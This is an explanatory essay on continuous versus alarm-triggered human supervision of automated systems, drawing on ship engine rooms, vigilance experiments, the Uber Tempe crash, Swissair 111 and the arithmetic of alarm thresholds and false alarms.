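# Continuous and condition-triggered human supervision of autonomous systems, and what triggers fail to detect

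## Continuous, scheduled and condition-triggered supervision

Human supervision of an autonomous system means that a person can notice when the system is going wrong and step in. The person may watch the system the whole time it runs, or may do other work or sleep until a signal of risk calls them. Ships have used both arrangements since the 1960s. In a conventional engine room, an engineer stands watch beside the machinery day and night. In an unattended engine room, the duty engineer may be in bed, and an alarm sounds in the cabin when an instrument registers a fault. Gray, a surveyor for Lloyd's Register, the British society that inspects and classes ships, wrote in *Unattended Machinery Spaces in Ships* that the engineer then goes to the main control station, accepts the alarm, finds the fault on the console and corrects it. Relying on alarms saves a great deal of labour, but someone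 must work out beforehand which signals matter. The hard question is whether this arrangement can catch a failure that nobody foresaw.

### Unattended engine rooms

When the Kinkasan Maru went to sea in 1961, her builders hailed her as the first "automated" ship. Of the new ships that Lloyd's Register classed in 1962, Gray counted 1.7 per cent as automated; by 1966 the share was 37.5 per cent. The word covered anything from tidier instruments to full remote control, and only a small number of these ships ran with nobody in the engine room. One was the Danish tanker Selma Dan, which had kept no engine-room watch since April 1964, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1967). Usually the engine room was unattended for only part of the day. Gray gives four in the afternoon to six in the morning as a typical period, with one engineer on call. As far as he knew, no shipowner was operating an ocean-going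 ship with the engine room unattended 24 hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with the account of the Selma Dan. Engineers went back on watch in narrow waters and in fog. Open water in good visibility was what would later be called the operational envelope, the conditions in which a system is approved to run without a person attending.

Regulation followed over the next two decades. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), which the UN's shipping body adopted under its earlier name, calls for alarms, controls and instruments to compensate for moving the watchkeeper to a place where he can no longer see, smell, feel or hear the start of something dangerous. Amendments to the international convention on safety at sea, which came into force in 1984 and are reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary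 Machinery* (1984), require a ship with an unattended machinery space to be as safe as one with a manned space. The alarm system must connect to at least one engineer's cabin, and a further alarm must call the engineers if nobody responds to the first within a limited time.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on Passenger Ships and Cargo Ships* (1999) requires the officer navigating the ship to be physically present on the bridge, or in a room directly attached to it, throughout the watch, but requires the duty engineer only to be "immediately available and on call".

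The most obvious reason owners wanted unattended engine rooms was to save money. The U.S. Naval Institute compared a conventional American cargo ship carrying 49 people with an automated one carrying 35, and found that the monthly wage bill fell 23.8 per cent, from $48,964 to $37,304. But the automated ship still had an engineer on watch, and part of the saving came from other changes, such as coatings that needed less painting. The figure therefore covers automation as a whole and is little guide to what an unattended engine room alone would save. Gray gave more weight to owners' difficulty in hiring and keeping engineer officers, who could work an eight-hour day like their colleagues ashore if the engine room ran unattended overnight.

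Two further reasons for condition-triggered supervision apply well beyond ships. People are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, so continuous watching may be less effective than it seems. A person who is called only occasionally can also supervise several systems at once, or do another job between calls.

### Three arrangements

In continuous supervision, a person watches the system, or approves each of its actions, for as long as it runs. In scheduled supervision, a person checks the system at fixed or random times, regardless of its signals. In condition-triggered supervision, a person checks the system only when a defined condition is met. The trigger is the rule or model that turns measurements into a decision to call someone, and the alert is the message sent to that person.

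*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that makes a similar division. In its template for documenting oversight, designers record whether monitoring is real-time, scheduled or conditional on other events. The worked example from air traffic control uses all three. Controllers monitor their own sector continuously, other staff review performance trends weekly or monthly, and a safety incident triggers a separate review.

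Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery is harder to classify. They describe the patient's monitoring as continuous, through displays and alerts several times an hour. But the pump also adjusts insulin during sleep, when the patient supervises nothing until an alarm sounds. At night, at least, supervision is condition-triggered and fails in the same ways as other supervision of that kind.

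The *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* proposes three levels for unmanned surface craft that match these arrangements fairly well. The report comes from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, a US partnership that evaluates ocean instruments.

| Level | What the person does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | Watches continuously, ready to act | Continuous supervision |
| Monitored | Does other tasks, checks at regular intervals, relies partly on alarms | Scheduled and condition-triggered supervision together |
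| Independent | Reviews status from time to time, relies largely on alarms | Mostly condition-triggered supervision |

The level depends on telemetry as well as the operator's habits. ACT does not count an operation as attended without constant telemetry, however attentive the operator ashore is. At the independent level, the data link may be too poor for remote piloting and the craft too far away for anyone to reach it in time, so even an alert that arrives correctly may leave its recipient unable to act. ACT also describes a 20-foot survey boat that can display some of its own parameters but cannot raise an alarm, so somebody has to check it.

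The common AI terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are less useful here. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes the human on the loop as someone who monitors performance and intervenes as needed or when anomalies occur. That description fits both a person who watches a screen continuously and one who waits for a flag. The paper's own example is of the second kind, with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects from clinical trials and passes the cases it cannot handle to a human.

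Watching instruments also differs from watching the machine. When Gray presented his paper, a marine engineer named J. A. Duncan argued that an engine room with an engineer in its control station was manned. The IMO text, however, counts such a space as unattended unless the control room has effective visual supervision over it and someone physically inspects the machinery at reasonable intervals. A case from the same discussion supports the stricter view. On a new British motor ship under way, an inlet valve broke and fractured a piston crown, and cooling oil ran into the manifolds, caught fire and started a serious blaze at funnel level. People in the engine room stopped the engine quickly. People in the control room, who were on watch the whole time but were watching dials, noticed nothing unusual until the engine slowed down.

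An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. Some agents stop before each action until a person approves it. This is continuous supervision, even though a prompt calls for the person's attention, because the prompt appears before every action and doesn't depend on an estimate of risk. No action can go ahead unreviewed because a trigger failed to fire. If a harmful action does go ahead, the person saw the request and approved it, so the arrangement has the weaknesses of human attention that come with continuous supervision. Gaube and colleagues similarly define "real-time oversight" as continuous monitoring in which a person can halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs. If the agent asks only about actions that a rule rates as risky, supervision becomes condition-triggered, and its safety depends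 on the rule.

A person who approves every action still sees less than one who watches everything. They see what the agent proposes to do, which may tell them little about the action's effects an hour later.

### From condition to action

Condition-triggered supervision works only if a series of things goes right. Engine rooms provide examples of nearly every way it can fail.

1. A dangerous condition arises. The chain fails here if the condition changes nothing that the system measures.
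2. A sensor registers it. Dust can disable a fire detector in a ventilation trunk, and dense smoke can hide a flame from a detector that looks for flames.
3. A rule compares the reading with a threshold. The threshold may sit at a level that the reading never reaches, even while the machinery is failing.
4. An alert goes out. A broken alarm bell makes no sound, and no designer can arrange for a bell to fail by ringing.
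5. A person arrives. The time budget, meaning the time between the alert and the last moment at which a person can still prevent harm, may be shorter than the walk from the cabin, since engine-room fires develop in seconds.
6. The person understands what is wrong. Dozens of alarms can sound together and bury the fault that set them off.
7. The person acts. The means may be missing or slow to use: before anyone can flood an engine room with carbon dioxide, everybody has to get out of it.

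The threshold failure is the least obvious of these. In Gray's example, two diesel generators share a ship's electrical load. If one breaks down, the other briefly has to carry the whole load, and a relay should detect the overload and disconnect less important equipment. Engineers set that relay close to the generator's full rated load. After some years of service, and especially in tropical air, the diesel engine can no longer produce an overload. It strains and stops before the current reaches the relay's setting, and the ship loses all power. Every component of the protection system works, but the relay is set for more power than the engine can now produce.

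A. H. Stobbs, another engineer who commented on the paper, described a failure of understanding during a survey of a large automated tanker. Someone tested the button that shuts off the fuel pumps remotely. The button sprang back, but the switch beneath it stayed open. Fuel pressure fell, then steam pressure, then the turbo-generators lost speed, oil pressure, vacuum and cooling water, and the ship blacked out. Each step set off its own red lights, bells and klaxons, with a recorded voice over them, until nobody could hear the chief engineer's orders. The alarms correctly signalled the consequences, but only the man who had pressed the button knew the cause. Engineers still disagree about how such alarms should work. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that the marine engineers' institute, around the time of an IMO meeting in January 2026, asked for performance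 standards for engine-room alarms separate from those for bridge alerts.

If each of the seven links in this chain works 99 times in 100, given that the links before it have worked, the whole chain works 0.99⁷ of the time, or about 93 times in 100. Fitting a second sensor helps because, as Gray says of detectors and bells, two are much less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. If the two sensors fail independently, the sensor link fails only once in 10,000 times, but the whole chain improves only to about 94 in 100, because each of the other six links still fails once in 100 times. Independence is also a strong assumption. H. N. E. Whiteside, who opened the discussion, said that many boiler accidents on land had happened because the ordinary water-level control and the low-water alarm were not entirely separate, so one fault disabled both.

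Supervision by a person standing next to the machine depends on fewer steps than condition-triggered supervision, because nobody has to set a threshold or wake a supervisor. The person still has to notice a problem, understand it and be able to act. Gaube and colleagues list much the same preconditions for any human oversight: the information must be available, the overseer must detect and interpret it, and a workable intervention must exist.

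### Known failures and novel failures

Sometimes an alarm stays silent during a kind of failure that its designers anticipated and fitted a trigger for. The dusty fire detector is one example. The overload relay is another, since Gray calls the sequence a frequent cause of blackouts. Engineers can find such misses by testing. The IMO recommends testing the fire-detection system with simulated smoke or flame under varying conditions of engine operation and ventilation. Engineers can then clean the sensor, move it or reset the threshold, and measure whether the misses become rarer.

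A novel failure is a kind of failure that the designers did not anticipate. Cleaning does not help with it, and nobody can write a test for it in advance. In the arithmetic above, one link then has a near-zero chance of working, so the reliability of the others hardly matters. Coverage is the share of failures that belong to kinds the designers built the trigger to detect. A trigger can catch nearly everything within its coverage and score well in every trial, even though the designers can only guess how large that coverage is.

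The line between known and novel failures is not always sharp. Everyone who designs an engine room anticipates fire. Gray's list of obvious places for detectors includes oil purifiers, tank tops, boiler fronts and the main switchboard, and he warned that foam systems installed over "known areas of risk" might be useless against a fire somewhere unusual, such as at a fractured oil pipe. When judging a trigger, it is sensible to classify failures at the level of detail at which designers choose sensors and thresholds. A fire at funnel level from a broken valve is then novel for that trigger if the designers never considered fire in that place or from that cause, even though the word "fire" appears in the specification. Failures that designers foresee but leave uncovered because a sensor would cost too much are not novel.

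A novel failure may still be noticed, though perhaps late, if it disturbs something that a trigger measures, much as the slowing engine eventually alerted the people in the control room. The worst case is a silent failure, which produces no alert or visible error. A known kind of failure can also be silent if the sensor that should detect it has stopped working.

The 1984 rules that the U.S. Coast Guard reproduces call for an alarm system indicating "any fault requiring attention". Read literally, that includes faults nobody has imagined, so no installation can comply. In practice, a ship has alarms for the faults somebody thought to list, such as low lubricating-oil pressure, hot cooling water, low boiler water and a failed burner flame. Whiteside observed that watchkeepers in manned engine rooms had put out many minor fires, which they generally found without such a list, by sight or smell,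 but he gave no figure for the fires they missed.

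## What a full-time human monitor catches and misses

Whiteside had no figure for how many fires engine-room watchkeepers missed. Psychologists began counting such misses because British airborne radar operators, searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines in the Second World War, overlooked more and more blips as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, describes the operators as extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

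### The decline over a watch

Mackworth published his first results in 1948. In his Clock Test, people watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white face, one equal step each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

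Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The break restored it completely. Shalev calls the decline drastic, a strong word for a change of that size. Misses at the start of a watch matter at least as much. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detection falls from about 85 to 75 per cent in one, and from roughly 70 to a little above 50 per cent in the other two. Even fresh watchers missed between 15 and 33 signals in every hundred.

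Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that detection during a watch depended mainly on how detectable the signal was before the watch began, whether it moved, and how long the watch lasted. For stationary signals, the loss in detection was small, and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He sharply criticized the evidence because few experimenters had measured initial detectability, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

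Telling people the job is important doesn't seem to help much. Mackworth warned one group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that more signals would follow, but their performance did not improve. Another group, who were waiting for a telephone call, did worse overall but improved sharply when they received a message after an hour urging them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* attributes that improvement to the interruption, because urging people on had no effect by itself in Mackworth's experiments.

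Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, distinguishes between missing more signals because of lower sensitivity and missing more because of greater reluctance to report. In this model, each movement of the pointer makes an impression on the watcher, and the strength of that impression varies at random but is greater on average for skips than for ordinary steps. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The watcher reports a skip when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the criterion. If d′ is 3 and the criterion is two standard deviations above the average for ordinary steps, the watcher reports 84 per cent of skips and wrongly reports 2.3 per cent of ordinary steps. If the watcher becomes more reluctant to report and the criterion rises by a third of a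 standard deviation, hits fall to 75 per cent and false alarms to 1 per cent, although d′ is still 3.

Researchers still dispute which change causes the decline. Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to the criterion, while others by Jane Mackworth and Taylor pointed to sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* supports a third possibility, that watchers stop paying attention for a while because they look away, doze or daydream. In the data, these lapses resemble a mixture of the other two changes. The cause matters in practice because a clearer display helps someone who struggles to see the signal but does little for someone who has stopped looking.

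People are less likely to catch a signal when it is rare. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2 to 36 per cent in 1969, both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Mackworth's watchers had something to report every couple of minutes, whereas a duty engineer or a test driver may wait months for a serious fault. Laboratory detection rates therefore probably overstate how often people catch rare faults, although many real faults are more conspicuous than the skipped clock step Mackworth's watchers were looking for.

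### Watching a machine that usually works

Mackworth's watchers had only their own eyes to rely on, whereas someone who supervises automation usually has other work to do and is watching a system that is nearly always right. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in a flight simulation. Volunteers did some tasks by hand while automation dealt with faults in another part of the system, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and rose and fell for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers in the constant group caught about a third of the automation's failures, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. When people had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

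The single-task result suggests that automation complacency, as this is usually called, is a reasonable way of dividing attention rather than laziness. A person with three tasks learns nothing new by checking a machine that behaves the same way every time, so they shift their attention to the tasks that need it. When the automation's reliability varies, they continue to have a reason to check. Checking less saves effort on ordinary days, but it also means nobody is watching when the machine fails.

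In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full-motion simulator as the "pilot monitoring", the crew member who watches while the other flies. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours. They had to call out when the aircraft approached or left assigned altitudes, a routine duty on every flight. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot missed none.

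The pilots' performance did not decline during the watch. The flight segments averaged 16.5 minutes, and laboratory studies often find most of the decline within that time. The pilots never monitored for long without a break, because radio calls and other cockpit duties kept interrupting them. These interruptions also led them to miss more callouts: they made 82 per cent of callouts when they were doing nothing else, and 42 per cent when they were talking or handling equipment.

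About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. In 36 per cent of cases, it had nothing to do with the flight. During arrivals, when one altitude followed another without a gap, pilots who reported stray thoughts just after a callout was due had made 68 per cent of their callouts, compared with 91 per cent for those who were focused on the task. On the final approach, which had more gaps, the pilots with stray thoughts did better, making 92 per cent of their callouts compared with 70 per cent. Casner and Schooler think that pilots fitted their daydreaming into quiet moments when they could. The 92 per cent figure is based on only 13 callouts, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

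The label "monitor" also seems to affect attention. When the automation was flying, both pilots were supervising it, but their minds wandered at 41 per cent of the probes when they held the monitoring role and at 21 per cent when they were officially flying.

These pilots knew exactly which events to look for, and an experimenter sat behind them, so the 25 per cent is a miss rate for listed events under favourable conditions, although a missed callout is far less serious than a missed emergency. Adding more watchers helps less than it would if their misses were independent, because people in the same cockpit share the same expectations and distractions. With independent misses, four pilots who each missed one event in four would all miss the same event only once in 256 times. In 2013, an airliner with four pilots in the cockpit slowed to an unsafe speed on approach to San Francisco and crashed.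 Casner and Schooler recount that none of the four noticed the falling airspeed on the instrument in front of them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, set out the general argument before most of these experiments took place. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and with two new jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring because they cannot keep their attention on something where very little happens for longer than about half an hour. They become bad at taking over because skills fade without practice, and because someone who has not been controlling a process has little idea of its current state. A company also installs automation because it does the job better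 than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

The evidence supports the claim about monitoring, but the half-hour limit is too simple. Teichner reported only a small loss for stationary signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. The same was true of the 747 pilots over a shorter period. When performance declines, at least half of the drop comes in the first 15 minutes, so an organisation that rotates its watchers every 30 minutes will still see most of the drop in every turn, in addition to the signals that fresh watchers miss.

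Researchers have tested takeover more directly. Eighteen experiments between 1990 and 2013 compared two or more degrees of automation, from systems that only gather or analyse information to systems that choose and carry out an action. More automation helped routine performance, with an average rank correlation of +0.51 (on a scale from −1 to +1). But people who had been relying on more automation generally coped worse when it broke down and they had to work by hand, with an average correlation of −0.34. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29.

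The damage looked greatest where automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured such performance. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such studies cannot support conclusions about complex workplaces, whose behaviour is essentially unpredictable and differs in kind from that of simple systems. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it gives no reason to think that a control-room operator who has done nothing for six hours will be better prepared than a student who has done nothing for 20 minutes.

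People may not use the time automation frees up to think ahead. *Thoughts in Flight*, an earlier paper by Casner and Schooler, cites experiments in which pilots using high levels of automation failed to answer basic questions about their situation, or even to know where they were. But in the 747 simulator, the monitoring pilots' minds wandered about a third of the time whether the other pilot was using the automation or flying by hand, so at least some of the problem comes from watching anyone or anything else do the work.

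None of these experiments tests the irony about checking, because an altitude callout or a skipped step has an obvious right answer. The experiments don't show whether an operator can recognise a bad decision by a system that usually makes better decisions than the operator does.

Bainbridge's argument also counts against relying on alarms. If people cannot watch a system for long, an alarm lets them do something else, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Condition-triggered supervision therefore still requires someone to monitor the trigger.

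### The Tempe crash

Many cars now steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, which raises the same problem with less time to recover from a lapse. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between driving with this automation and driving without it. This suggests that supervising the car still takes mental effort. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether drivers using the automation look away from the road more often.

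On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and the system, and to take control if the car was about to do something dangerous. Some months earlier Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so the driver also had to log events that a second person used to record.

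The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

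The system gave the driver none of this information. It identified a collision risk 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake unnecessarily. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had not designed that system to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so.

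She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency.

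Watching television at the wheel is misconduct that goes well beyond a daydream, but Uber had also made the driver the only safeguard on a system that usually worked, with nothing to do most of the time. A rule telling her to pay attention does not change those conditions. The experiments suggest that some drivers in that position will stop watching, just as some ship watchkeepers fall asleep or leave the bridge.

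### What a present watcher can notice

Tempe is also the best argument for having a human monitor. In 5.6 seconds, the software failed to classify a woman pushing a bicycle consistently, while a person looking through the windscreen would not have needed to classify her. People can use general knowledge to recognise that something is wrong before they know what it is. They can also use evidence that no designer chose to measure, such as a smell, a vibration or a colleague's odd tone of voice. The people in the engine room who stopped the British motor ship after its piston crown fractured had this advantage over the people watching dials in the control room.

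The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's 2003 report on Swissair Flight 111 describes a crew that noticed a fault before any alarm. On 2 September 1998, about 53 minutes after leaving New York for Geneva, the pilots smelled something unusual in the cockpit. A fire was starting above the ceiling, in a space without smoke or fire detectors. About 13 minutes passed between the first smell and the rapid series of system failures on the flight recorder. For most of that time, the pilots could detect the fire there only with their own senses.

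The pilots smelled a fire that no sensor had detected, but they could not tell what was burning or reach it. At first they thought the smell came from the air conditioning, a reasonable guess because cabin air carries odours from many harmless sources. They turned towards Halifax once they were sure they could see smoke. The fire spread too fast, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. The Board calculated that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had begun the quickest possible descent when they first radioed for help, a few minutes after noticing the smell.

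There is a good deal of evidence about how often human monitors miss known events, but almost none about how often they catch failures that no instrument was set up to detect. Experimenters list the signals in advance so that they know what counts as a hit. If one of the 747 pilots had noticed a strange noise from the simulator, it would not have appeared among the 142 callouts. Accident records are biased towards misses, since investigators write hundreds of pages about a missed warning and usually nothing about the engineer who smelled hot insulation and switched off a pump.

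The comparison with triggers could depend on this missing number. Suppose a trigger leads to a successful rescue in 93 per cent of the failures it covers, the figure from the seven-link chain, and in none of the others. Suppose a full-time watcher catches 75 per cent of the known kinds, the pilots' score, and an unknown share w of the novel ones. If the trigger covers a share c of all failures, the watcher prevents more failures than the trigger when w is greater than 0.18c/(1 − c).

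| Coverage of the trigger | Share of novel failures the watcher must catch to do better |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | Impossible (more than all of them) |
| 80 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18 per cent |

These inputs come from an assumed chain and a single cockpit task, and the sum counts every failure as equally harmful. The trigger outperforms even an excellent watcher when its coverage is high, but at 50 per cent coverage a fairly inattentive watcher outperforms it. Designers can estimate the 93 and the 75 by testing, but they have no comparable way to measure c or w, because both depend on failures that nobody has thought of yet.

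## How a trigger decides when to call a person

For the kinds of failure they anticipated, designers can measure how often a trigger fires when it should and how often it gives a false alarm. Simple calculations with these two rates explain much of the trouble people have with alarms.

### From a measurement to an alert

An instrument's raw output is rarely fit to compare with a limit. Software first removes noise, such as small, rapid oscillations, and then checks that the signal is trustworthy. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, calls these steps signal filtering and signal validation.

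A wrong reading is hard to detect when it looks normal. On 24 July 1994, an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. An alarm that relied on the displayed position could not have revealed the blockage.

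The software then compares the reading with a limit, and the right limit often depends on what the system is doing. Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe launched in October 1998, carried software that checked the probe's sensors. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that a normal turning rate during a manoeuvre might be abnormal during cruise, and that readings from the ion engine could be irrelevant while the probe was steering with its other thrusters. The software therefore had to work out what the probe was doing before it could choose the limits, and a mistake at that step would have made every later comparison unreliable.

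A reading that hovers around its limit can switch an alarm on and off many times a minute. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved some way back from the limit, or with a delay, which keeps the alarm off until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. A delay leaves less time to respond. Ten seconds of delay hardly matter when a bearing is warming slowly, but Uber's one-second delay used up most of the time left before the Tempe crash.

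Finally, the software may combine several readings into one alarm, rank it by urgency and choose how to contact someone. For Deep Space 1, the plan was to use email for routine events, a pager for significant ones and perhaps a synthesised voice call for emergencies. Somebody had to acknowledge every message. The ranking could change during the mission. Engineers might treat a device that reset itself as urgent in the first weeks, when nobody expected it, and as interesting a few months later.

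### How many alerts are real

Three numbers describe how a trigger performs on the failures it covers. The hit rate, h, is the share of failures that produce an alert. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of normal periods that produce one anyway. The base rate, p, is the share of all periods in which something really is going wrong. Real alerts then occur in a share hp of all periods and false ones in a share f(1 − p), so:

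share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a trigger checks a machine once an hour. The machine fails in 0.1 per cent of hours (p = 0.001), and the trigger raises an alert in 99 per cent of the hours with a failure (h = 0.99) and 1 per cent of the hours without one (f = 0.01). In a million hours, the machine fails in 1,000, and the trigger raises an alert in 990 of those. It also raises 9,990 false alarms in the other 999,000 hours. Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts are real, or about 9 per cent, even though the trigger is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not the machine has failed.

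Raising the hit rate, h, to 1 increases the share of alerts that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand raises it to 50 per cent. When failures are rare, nearly all alerts come from hours without a failure, so the false-alarm rate largely determines whether an alert is worth responding to.

This complicates Gray's advice to fit two detectors instead of one. If their errors are independent, letting either detector sound the alarm raises the hit rate to 99.99 per cent. But it also nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, and only about 5 per cent of alerts are real, so people may ignore them. Requiring both detectors to agree lowers the hit rate to 98 per cent, but 91 per cent of alerts are real, which may make people more likely to believe them.

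A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows how often the trigger makes a decision. If the same trigger made an independent decision every second instead of every hour, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 864 false alarms a day.

### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory also applies to triggers, with the threshold in place of a human watcher's criterion. A trigger with a hit rate (h) of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate (f) of 0.01 has a d′ of about 4.65. If d′ stays the same, changing the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms.

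When a trigger should call a person depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let M be the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm, and q the probability, given a particular reading, that something is wrong. The expected loss is qM from staying silent and (1 − q)F from calling, so the trigger should call whenever q is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is about one in a thousand, so even a well-designed trigger can be wrong most of the time it fires.

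For the trigger above, with the base rate still at 0.001, the best threshold gives these results:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per million hours | False alarms per million hours | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.7% | 0.24% | 33 | 2,400 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 10 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 2 | 33,500 | 3% |

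Going from the middle row to the bottom row prevents about eight misses and adds about 23,500 false alarms, or roughly 3,100 for each extra failure caught. The extra alarms may still be worthwhile when a miss means losing a ship.

The threshold also depends on the base rate of failures. If failures become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the best threshold rises about as much as it would if each miss did a tenth of the harm. A trigger for a very rare failure should therefore be less sensitive than one for a common failure that does equal harm. The calculation is correct, but it means that a rare failure is more likely to go undetected when it happens.

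Changing the threshold cannot make up for a score that poorly separates the cases that need a person from those that don't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an external test of a sepsis model already in use in hospitals. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the scores follow the model used here, d′ is about 0.47, and a hospital would have to accept alerts for about 97 per cent of patients without sepsis to catch 99 per cent of sepsis cases.

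### What false alarms do to people

These calculations give each false alarm a fixed penalty, such as the walk from the cabin to the control station. But a false alarm also affects how someone responds to the next alert. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a task to do while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. Most of the others answered either all the alarms or none.

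If people treated the triggers in the table in the same way, they would deal with 28 per cent of failures at the highest threshold, 9 per cent at the middle one and 3 per cent at the lowest. The lowest threshold, which is the most cautious setting, would then be the most dangerous. The exact figures are unreliable, because they extend the finding far below the 25 per cent that the experiment covered and because a ship's engineer has stronger reasons to respond to a call than a laboratory volunteer. But the trend is probably right, so a designer who ignores how people respond will set the threshold too low.

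Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance. A person complies with a trigger by acting when an alert sounds, and relies on it by getting on with other work when there is no alert. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that people answer late or stop answering, while misses should reduce reliance, so that people start checking the instruments themselves. Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006, when they had students fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems with an imperfect automatic aid.

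Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. In a 2007 experiment by McCarley and colleagues, 32 students did a tracking task while an aid watched for system faults. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, whereas an aid prone to false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. People who stop trusting the alerts apparently also stop trusting that no alert means no fault.

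That extra checking is a drawback if the trigger was meant to free the person for other work. But it is also a safeguard, because a person who still looks at the instruments may notice a failure that the trigger missed. A very good trigger removes that safeguard, much as automation of constant reliability did in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues.

### Alarm floods

Process plants have more experience with excessive alarms than almost any other industry, and they have used it to set numerical limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes at each operator's console during steady operation, and rates more than two in that time as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. A console with 2,000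 alarms meets the target only if each alarm sounds, on average, no more than once a fortnight.

Real plants have far exceeded the target alarm rate. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant whose operators handled at least three or four hundred alarms a day. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during one incident, nearly 120 times the target. IChemE Safety Centre warns that when the rate is too high even in steady operation, operators stop believing the alarms and develop a habit of ignoring them.

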